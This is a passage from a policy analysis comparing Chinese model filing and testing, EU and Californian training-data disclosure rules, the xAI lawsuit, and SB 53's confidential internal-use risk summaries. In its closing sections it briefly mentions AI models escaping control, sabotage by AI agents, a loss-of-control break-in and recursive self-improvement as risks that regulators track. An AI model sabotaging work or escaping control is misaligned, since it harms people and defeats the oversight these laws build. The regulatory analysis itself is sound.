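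The assessment is also unlikely to reveal a dataset that the company left out of its records. To check where the data came from, an evaluator samples at least 10% of the company's open-source datasets and purchase records, plus 1,000 items that the company collected itself, and looks for licences, contracts and collection logs. This may catch a dataset with a missing licence, but all of the samples come from what the company has recorded.

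The standard's drafters included Baidu, DeepSeek, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, and government research institutes, so several of the companies that must pass the tests helped to write them. Their involvement probably made the requirements more practical, and may explain why so many of them call for documents that a large company can readily produce. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubted that the stricter requirements were enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

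### Who gets through, and how long it takes

According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed the large-model filing by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 apps or functions built on them. The figures for the end of August come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), and the 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Subtracting 2025's additions gives the totals for the end of 2024.

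| End of | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. The increase could be due to more reviewers or lighter reviews, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

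There are no equivalent figures for refusals, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail. A company whose model does badly adjusts it and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed the filing. Some of the rest may not have been trying to file, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to put them online.

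Delays are better documented. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering fully reviewing only high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies. By February 2026, Beijing officials were advertising one-on-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in China. Two months is still a long wait for a company that releases a new model every quarter, and some companies may launch abroad first.

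Companies that skip the filing risk a penalty. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law firm's review of 2025, found that local penalties were mainly for poor content control and missing filings. In April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* reports that failure to file was first on the campaign's list of targets. By July the campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That total covers every kind of violation in the first phase, including missing labels and unsafe training data, so it is not a count of products that failed to file.

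### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether filing is only registration or works more like a licence. Bit Wise contrasts the views of Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan. Zhang cites lawyers' observation that many companies only have to register their assessments with a local office, while Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Liu (2025), in the journal of the Nanjing Institute of Technology, wants the law to treat the algorithm filing as an administrative fact, which in Chinese law does not itself grant or remove rights. He also criticises the unclear limits on what officials can ask for.

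Zhang and Liu have a good case about the older filing, since a company can launch first and file afterwards. Sheehan's description fits the evidence on the large-model filing better, because officials test the model before the public can use it and can keep it offline by never saying they are satisfied. In a notice of 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security similarly described filing as a procedure for market entry, though it added that filing was not proof of safety.

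The power to delay a launch gives the CAC leverage that most regulators lack, because a company waiting to launch has a strong reason to answer questions quickly and change its model when asked. The EU's AI Office can back its requests under the AI Act with the threat of a fine, which is slower. Bit Wise also found signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

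### Real testing of answers, weaker checks on data

Officials do not review everything on the detailed forms equally seriously. They can find out whether a model will criticise the Communist Party by typing questions into a test account, so they don't need to rely on the self-assessment for that. The lawyers agreed that this kind of content was central to the tests, though the CAC does not publish its questions. Some of them believed that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* likewise attributes the emphasis of the national standards to the leadership's worries about objectionable output.

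The police notice of December 2026 covered inspections of models and services that had already been filed or registered. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports that over 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. More than 200 AI services lacked the security grading that Chinese law requires of networks, and some companies' privacy policies did not match what they did with users' information.

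Leading model developers had left the vetting and training of outsourced data labellers entirely to their suppliers, and neither knew nor checked what the suppliers were doing. The national standard requires companies to train and assess labellers, and a company's large-model filing includes its labelling rules. A company could therefore have filed good rules for work it never supervised. The police concluded that most operators still put their effort into making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable controls over data. One would expect this if companies concentrate on the requirements that officials actually check.

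In its account of the notice, the newspaper doesn't report how many companies the police inspected or how they chose them. If the police inspected companies they already suspected, 60% would overstate the problem across the industry. The police are also a separate authority from the CAC and have their own reasons to show that filing isn't enough. Still, the finding about labellers concerns leading developers.

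Limited expertise may be part of the explanation. Sheehan and Du cite a report of an early meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Officials in that position can tell if an attachment is missing but can't easily judge whether its contents make sense. The CAC has had several years to improve since then, and the national standard now gives its staff and outside evaluators a procedure to follow.

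A filing can be useful later even if nobody reads it closely at first, because it puts the company's claims on record. The police warned that inspectors may treat a company's written rules as evidence of mismanagement if it cannot prove it carried them out. Sheehan and Du also saw the 2022 registry as a base for later regulation. Before it existed, officials did not know which influential algorithms there were, and even a sketchy list would show them where to demand more. The large-model filing, introduced the following year, suggests that they were right.

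### What a list of services can reveal

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* compiled all the CAC's published records on generative tools, 3,739 as of April 2025, most of them filings under the deep-synthesis rules. About 22% came from organisations with ties to the state and 0.5% from foreign companies. The records also let Trivium separate tools offered to other businesses from consumer apps, which gave it a rough way to identify serious developers.

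The list has no figures on size or compute, so it is a poor guide to which companies lead. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, while DeepSeek had three. Baidu's ERNIE model appears more than once because the company sells it both to the public and to businesses. Of the 3,739 entries, 971 included the words "large model", and Trivium suspected that most of these were lightly adjusted copies of a few well-known models.

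The register is better at exposing services that haven't filed. The CAC requires apps already on the market to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so a user or an app store can notice when the number is missing. In 2025 the CAC's Shanghai office had 15 platforms, including the video site Bilibili, remove unfiled AI products and the advertising for them. However, the police found that many companies building on someone else's model still believed that the model's filing covered them too.

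### A proposal to register models instead

McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024 that all frontier models be listed on national registers. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and developers that failed to register would be fined a percentage of their turnover. Registration would not involve approval. McKernon and colleagues argue that tests and safety standards for AI are too immature to be used to decide which models may be released, and that licensing would slow developers down and impose rules whose effects nobody yet understands.

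China's record gives this argument some support. The CAC was testing models well before the national standard took effect in late 2025, and lawyers told Bit Wise that what happened to one company might not happen to another three months later. But the proposal gives officials nothing like China's power to delay a launch to make a developer answer follow-up questions.

Its entries would be far more useful for comparing models. Developers would report a model's size and compute and the amount, type and origin of its training data, so an official could check the figures against one another, as with the EU's form. The Chinese register's published entries do not allow this. McKernon and colleagues thought that existing registries, including China's, gave governments too little information about architecture, compute and security. However, they describe only the basic Chinese filing due within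 10 days and omit the tests before launch, so they understate what the CAC can learn.

The register would also be much shorter. Under the proposal, a model would qualify by exceeding a threshold for parameters, compute or training data, set just above the level of the most capable models at the time. Smaller models might qualify if they were for sensitive fields such as biotechnology. Pet apps would no longer be listed, and officials would have time to read the remaining entries.

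Developers could group related models into families and keep full information only on the model that ranks highest on each measure. If Heron used the most compute of Calder's models and a related model, Heron Law, trained on the most text, Calder would maintain entries for both and could leave out the smaller variants. This would avoid a list as long as Alibaba's 66 entries, but it would miss a small model that had become unusually good at something the registry did not measure.

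There is little sign that companies update their entries in China's register twice a year, as the proposal would require. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 mentions only one service whose filing information had changed. With 1,112 services on file at the end of August, a twice-yearly rule would have produced about 370 confirmations or corrections in those two months. The CAC may announce only changes to the published details, and companies may tell their provincial office about the rest. But generative AI companies replace their models often, and the national standard leaves it to them to do the new safety assessment after a major update.

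## Training data: dataset lists or high-level summaries

China's internet regulator collects the names and sources of training datasets but doesn't publish them. The European Union and California instead make developers describe their training data in public, so authors, publishers and website owners can read the same document as officials. Rival developers can read it too, which is one reason lawmakers in both places required only a summary.

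Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. According to recital 107, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and could list the main data collections and describe the rest in prose. The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation form, whose data fields only officials see, but their developers must still publish the summary.

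### What the EU template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025) created a compulsory form for the summary the Act requires. How much detail developers must give depends on where the data came from.

The developer must name and link to each "large" public dataset. A dataset is public if anyone can download it for free, and large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the developer used for one type of content, such as text or video. The list can therefore include at most 33 datasets for each type of content. The developer need only describe the other public datasets in general terms.

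Suppose 30 of Heron's 41 datasets are public and together contain 6 trillion tokens of text. Calder would have to name only those with more than 180 billion tokens. If one of the 30 was a collection of a million books, at 130,000 tokens a book, it would contain 130 billion tokens and Calder would not have to name it.

The rules for private data are looser. A developer that licensed data from rights holders ticks a box to confirm this and states the type of content. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the agreements because they are parties to them, but a writer whose publisher signed on her behalf may not know. Developers have to name private datasets from other suppliers only if the public already knows of them.

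If the developer used its own crawlers to collect data from websites, the template requires the crawlers' names and purposes, the months they ran, and how they behaved, including whether they respected paywalls and robots.txt (a file in which website owners tell crawlers what not to collect). The developer must also describe the content in some detail and list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

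If Calder had crawled 5 million domains, it would have to list 500,000 of them. A small company with the same crawl would have to list only 1,000.

The remaining fields are short. The developer states whether it trained on its users' data and, if so, which services the data came from. It names any publicly available models that generated synthetic data for it, and describes how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. It gives the total amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Heron's 23 trillion tokens fall in the top range.

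The template treats Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, as a public dataset. A developer that trains on Common Crawl must name it but doesn't have to list any of the websites in it. Leaving out the websites does little harm if the developer also states which snapshots it used, because anyone can then search those snapshots for a particular website.

The AI Office (2025) had proposed more detail in a January draft. Developers would have given the total size of their licensed data for each type of content and listed any private dataset that made up more than 5% of what they had acquired from suppliers other than rights holders. The think tank Open Future (2024) had wanted a weighted list of the top 5% of domains, or 100,000 domains, for each type of content. The final template has no weights, so developers don't have to reveal how much they took from each site.

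### One crawl, four lists

The January draft required the top 10% of domains "per type of data modality", meaning per type of content. The final template requires the top 10% of all domains, chosen "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether developers should count domains per type of content or overall, and how they should measure size. He added that such vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less.

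Suppose Calder crawls 30 websites, ten each for text, images and video, and has to list three of them. The table shows the six largest.

| Site | Content | Gigabytes | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video site A | video | 20,000 | 90,000 clips |
| Video site B | video | 12,000 | 70,000 clips |
| Video site C | video | 8,000 | 60,000 clips |
| Photo archive | images | 900 | 3 million pictures |
| Newspaper | text | 40 | 2 million pages |
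| Forum | text | 30 | 5 million pages |

Calder's list depends on how it counts:

| Method | Sites on the list |
|---|---|
| Overall, by gigabytes | Video sites A, B and C |
| Overall, by number of items | Forum, photo archive, newspaper |
| Per type, by gigabytes | Newspaper, photo archive, video site A |
| Per type, by number of items | Forum, photo archive, video site A |

No site appears on all four lists. If Calder expected the newspaper to sue, it could leave the newspaper out by counting gigabytes overall and listing three video sites. The words "representative manner" count against that choice, but they don't specify which of the other methods Calder should use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to "the top 10% of all domains", which doesn't settle the question either.

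### What developers have published

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the training data in the documents that accompanied these models.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, and four from smaller developers. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which Microsoft did not label as a summary under the Act.

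They scored these five documents on 242 points, such as whether the developer gave a contact address and whether it named its crawlers. Each document got 1, 0.5 or 0 on each point, multiplied by a weight for the point's importance. They then averaged the results into one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

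Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Small teams with few lawyers scored well, which shows that the template is not too difficult to complete.

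However, the scoring favours some developers, because each section of the template counts equally and a developer that did no crawling seems to get full marks for the section on crawling. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, scored 100% for transparency on private, crawled and user data. Bria, which trains only on licensed material, including images, got an A for usefulness partly because the template requires so little about such data. A large laboratory that uses every kind of source has many more chances to lose points. Blankvoort and colleagues also counted optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a C doesn't prove a breach of the Act. A high score doesn't prove that a developer listed everything it used.

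Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the scoring. The lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) on 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and graded 64. Most of the large developers had published at least one by then.

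| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. The lab also lists 46 models that, by its preliminary analysis, need a summary but don't seem to have one. They include four of IBM's Granite models and two from Writer, although IBM and Writer were the only companies that disclosed the compute of their final training runs to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

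The August post explains the low grades. Most developers named Common Crawl but not the snapshots they used, and none listed the websites it had crawled. Mistral and others did not name their crawlers. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft that it "may" use a particular method to filter illegal content. Google published one document for a whole family of models, although it had trained them differently. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the models' other documentation.

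The missing domain lists are the most serious gap, because the list is the template's only itemised field for crawled data. A developer that obtained all its web text from Common Crawl doesn't have to provide one, but a developer that names its own crawlers normally does. The AI Office could establish this breach by checking whether the field is empty, without visiting a developer or seeing any training data.

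In August 2026, the AI Office sent some of its first formal requests to companies that had not published a training data summary. Just before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) had reported that the office would probably deal with safety and security first. The office has not announced a fine over a training data summary.

### California's high-level summary

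California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California, whether or not users pay, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It has no size threshold and exempts only certain security, aviation and defence systems. Developers must post the summary on their own website before they release a system or change it substantially.

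California's law lists 12 topics for a "high-level summary" of training data but provides no form for it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) and *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (PPC Land, 2026) describe the topics, and the table compares them with the EU's fields.

| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
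|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Names of large public ones | Sources or owners; how the data serves the system's purpose |
| Amount | One of three ranges per type of content | Number and types of data points; ranges allowed |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and the type of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| Protected works | Measures to respect copyright holders' objections | Whether datasets contain protected works or are in the public domain |
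| Websites crawled | Top 10% of domains; crawler names | No separate topic |
| People's data | Whether the developer used user data, and from which services | Whether there is personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it | Whether the developer used it |
| Dates | Months of crawling; latest date of any data | Period of collection; date of first use |
| Processing | Removal of illegal content | Any cleaning or other processing |

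Read literally, California's law requires more than the EU's in some respects. Its phrase "sources or owners of datasets" could cover every supplier, including those that license data privately, and the law has no 3% threshold. Developers have read it far more loosely. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's statement groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives about 2018 as the start of collection. Readers can't tell from it what went into any one model. xAI's statement also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

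Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements as general, especially OpenAI's. He notes that the law doesn't define "high-level", and that by January 2026 California's attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcing the law. The law has no penalties of its own. The attorney general would probably have to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law and persuade a court that a given statement was not detailed enough. That would be much harder than showing that a developer had left a required field blank.

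### The trade-secret and free-speech case against AB 2013

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and posted its short statement the next day. Its argument is that the law requires much more than that statement, and that anything fuller would expose its secrets. The Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) report quotes the complaint, in which xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public".

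xAI's trade-secret claim against AB 2013 relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property, and publishing a trade secret destroys it. xAI argued on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. The claim is strongest for models developed before the law was enacted, which it also covers, because whether a company has lost property depends partly on whether it could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information.

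On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI could sue, because the state would not rule out acting against it, and that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had described the industry in general terms instead of its own practices. It had not claimed that any of its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it conceded in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

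The posted statements also count against xAI. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts what OpenAI and Anthropic have published, xAI can hardly claim that compliance requires it to reveal secrets. xAI has since published summaries for Grok models under the EU template, which California could cite too. But accepting more general statements makes the law less informative for authors, even though it also makes the law easier to defend in court.

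xAI argues that California is violating its free-speech rights by compelling it to speak. The outcome of this argument depends mostly on how demanding a test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show a compelling interest and a closely fitted rule. California wants the more lenient test that courts apply to factual statements about products. Its lawyers say the summaries help people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias or limitations, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

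Judge Bernal chose an intermediate test for commercial speech, under which the state must show that the law directly serves a substantial interest and requires no more than necessary. He found that the law probably passes the first part, since information about training data can help people choose between models. He considered the evidence on the second part too thin and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech. That was not enough for an injunction, which requires a likelihood of winning.

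xAI also argued that the law is too vague, because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is not exhaustive. The open-ended list gives the law something like a catch-all duty. The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, and held that a list can give fair warning without being complete. But the objection has some force. A developer that wants to comply still can't tell from the law whether "sources" means four categories or four thousand names.

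xAI appealed, and Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom". The appeal drew support for the state from outside groups. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes a brief from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology with almost 30 co-signatories. Its senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, expects California to win. But, as Transformer points out, a broad ruling for xAI would threaten other disclosure laws, and even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis for suing.

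Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge at the hearing on 18 November 2026, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions will remain open either way.

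### Should developers list every work?

Copyright belongs to particular works, so a novelist who wants to sue or negotiate a licence needs to know whether a developer copied her novel, and the developer has the evidence. A summary that lists only "licensed data, public data and synthetic data" doesn't help her, and a list of websites helps little, because a copy of her book may have come from a site she has never heard of. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) expected this to be rights holders' main complaint about the EU template. The French technology site Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* argues that without such information an author can hardly ever prove that a developer used a work.

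Rights holders can also argue that developers should have to identify the works they copied. A developer could search its copies in seconds, while thousands of authors would each have to pay a lawyer to find out whether their work was included.

A complete list would be long but manageable. If Heron's documents average 1,000 tokens, its 23 trillion tokens come from 23 billion documents. At 100 bytes per web address, the list would take up 2.3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and could be searched, though nobody could read it all.

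The developers' better argument is that the list could help a rival. Choosing and filtering sources is a large part of the work of building a model, and a competitor with Heron's full list of addresses could download most of the same pages and skip much of that work. A list of 500,000 domains would reveal less, because it wouldn't show which pages Calder kept or in what proportions it mixed them. The case for secrecy is therefore much weaker for the EU's domain list than for a list of works.

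A list of works would also be hard to compile accurately. A web address doesn't show who wrote the text or who owns the photographs on the page. The same article may appear on fifty sites, and a forum page may contain the work of a hundred people. Génération-NT reports that developers cite "technical complexity" and say they can't trace every source precisely. This is a fair objection to a list of works and owners, but not to a list of addresses, because a crawler could record those as it ran.

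The Commission decided against listing works because Article 53(1)(d) requires only a summary. Nils Rauer of the law firm Pinsent Masons supports that reading and says nobody should use the template to demand "overly detailed information". This is a sound reading of the current Act, but a summary may not give rights holders enough information to enforce their rights.

### What an enforcer would have to prove

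EU law generally lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has objected. To prove a breach, a newspaper would have to show that Calder copied its articles after the newspaper objected. Suppose the newspaper objected on 1 June 2025, and Calder's summary lists the newspaper's domain with a crawling period of January to December that year. The newspaper then knows that Calder took its content, but not whether this happened before or after 1 June. A list of articles without dates would not settle that either.

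The crawler's name is more useful here. If the newspaper knows it, it can search its own server records for visits after 1 June and count the pages the crawler took. Because these records are independent of Calder, the newspaper can also use them to detect a false answer. Giving the name takes developers almost no effort and reveals nothing that the owners of the crawled sites couldn't find in their own records. The method fails, though, if the crawler disguised itself or the newspaper deleted its records.

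If a summary names the Common Crawl snapshot used, rights holders can make a similar check by searching that snapshot. The AI Accountability Lab found that many summaries omit crawler names and snapshot versions, which are therefore among the details that would help website owners most.

Neither helps the novelist whose book reached Calder through somebody else's copy. She would need Calder to search the training data for her text, so her case for work-by-work disclosure is much stronger than the newspaper's. But Calder could answer individual queries without publishing a list, and a rival would gain almost nothing from learning that Heron's data included one novel.

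The Commission recommends something close to this. If a website isn't on the published list, developers should tell rights holders on request whether they scraped it and used its content. Answering is voluntary, and the answer concerns websites rather than works, so the novelist would have to guess which site had the copy. The recommendation also includes no independent check on a developer that answers no.

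Proving that a summary is incomplete is harder than proving that a field is empty. Suppose the newspaper's records show that Calder's crawler took 40 gigabytes, but the newspaper isn't on Calder's list. Calder can reply that the newspaper was outside the top 10%, and nobody outside the company can check, because the list doesn't give sizes. With a weighted list, as Open Future proposed, the newspaper could compare its 40 gigabytes with the smallest entry. If that entry was 5 gigabytes, Calder would need to explain the omission. The unclear counting method causes the same problem, since Calder could pick whichever method left the newspaper out.

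Proving a breach of AB 2013 would be even harder. California's attorney general could act against a company that posted nothing, or that denied using copyrighted material when it had used some. But if a company wrote only "publicly available internet data", he would have to argue that a "high-level summary" needs more detail, before judges who have already asked about the limits of the state's power. If his office issued guidance, such as a minimum list of sources, such a case would be easier to win, but xAI would also have something more specific to challenge.

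Information about training data also has uses unrelated to copyright. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a brief in which researchers argue that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions are in the training data, so the model's score reflects memory more than ability. Regulators that rely on test results would want to know about this, but neither the EU's domain list nor a list of book titles would show whether it had happened, because test questions can appear on any website. The AI Office or an independent evaluator would have to search the data, but the Commission has said that it will not check whether developers used specific content when it supervises the public summaries.

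## California's summaries of risk from internal use

California's AB 2013 covers training data, and a second state law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

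Most of SB 53 concerns documents that developers publish, but one clause requires the largest developers to send the state regular reports on the risks of using their own models internally.

### What developers publish and what they file

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

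| Document | Who produces it | When | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (public) | Large developers | Reviewed every year | Ten subjects, including how the company manages risk from internal use |
| Transparency report (public) | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Seven items; large developers add four summaries |
| Internal-use summary (confidential) | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A "summary of any assessment" |
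| Incident report (confidential) | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |

Calder's transparency report for Heron would contain seven items: Calder's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages Heron supports, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A customer could find most of this on a product page, and none of it concerns Heron's size, compute, training data or hardware. As a large developer, Calder would also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework.

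Only a release to third parties triggers this report. As long as Calder kept Heron for its own engineers, the confidential summary would be the only standing report containing anything specific to Heron.

### "A summary of any assessment"

Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer".

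The clause specifies very little. It doesn't itself require Calder to assess risk from internal use. Calder has that duty only because it must describe in its framework how it assesses the risk, and then follow the framework. But Calder writes the framework, so it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess the risk. The Act doesn't set a length or required fields for the summary, and doesn't require Calder to name the models or the tests. Calder could also tell Cal OES in writing that it would report once a year, and the state would have to argue that a yearly schedule was unreasonable.

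The clause does not cover Heron Mini, because its own training used far less compute than the threshold and SB 53 adds a parent model's compute only when the developer modifies the parent itself.

The California Legislature wrote in the Act's findings that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The summaries are mandatory, but the clause does not standardise them.

Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines the bill's August 2025 text, which still had a provision on publishing assessments of internal use. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments replaced these public assessments with confidential summaries for Cal OES. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The legislature therefore required less detail and limited who could see it, although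 confidentiality normally makes it easier to demand detail.

Cal OES has few powers over the summaries. It must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The Act requires the office to review developers' incident reports and lets it pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but neither provision covers the summaries.

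Cal OES also lacks the EU AI Office's express power to demand further information, such as the assessment behind a summary. An official who thought Calder's summary lacked detail could ask for more, but Calder could refuse without breaching SB 53.

The attorney general enforces the law and can sue a large developer that fails to send "a compliant document". He can also sue over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a company at that threshold could face a fine at least 15 times as large.

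### The first year

Developers file their summaries through an online portal. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the portal and quotes the clause on summaries, but gives no template, sample questions or guidance on length. It also gives no count of the summaries received. The public may never learn the number, because the yearly report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 only has to cover incidents.

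Cal OES's workload is probably small. The Bureau of Industry and Security's highest estimate for its own proposal was 15 companies. If that many filed every quarter, Cal OES would receive 60 summaries a year, or a little more than one a week.

Cal OES has at least one person well qualified to read the summaries. The California Council on Science and Technology's *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (2026) announced that Michael Chen had started as Cal OES's AI science advisor in June 2026, five months after the law took effect. His work includes the risks of internal use, such as sabotage by AI agents. Chen came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, where he worked on a review of one developer's report on sabotage risk. One expert can read a summary a week, but checking it against the company's test results and logs would take far longer, even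 if the company agreed to share them.

The governor doesn't seem to think companies' own documents are enough. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to gather experts to recommend changes to the law, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports. One idea was to have independent organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file. Companies file only summaries of their assessments of internal use, so a verifier would need access to the full assessments.

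The order also asked to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 currently counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Until the legislature changes this, a similar break-in that hurt nobody might appear only in an internal-use summary, and then only if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

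The experts reported on 18 November. They included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the reporting scheme that Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts want the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. They also want it to be able to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The article mentions no fine or lawsuit under SB 53.

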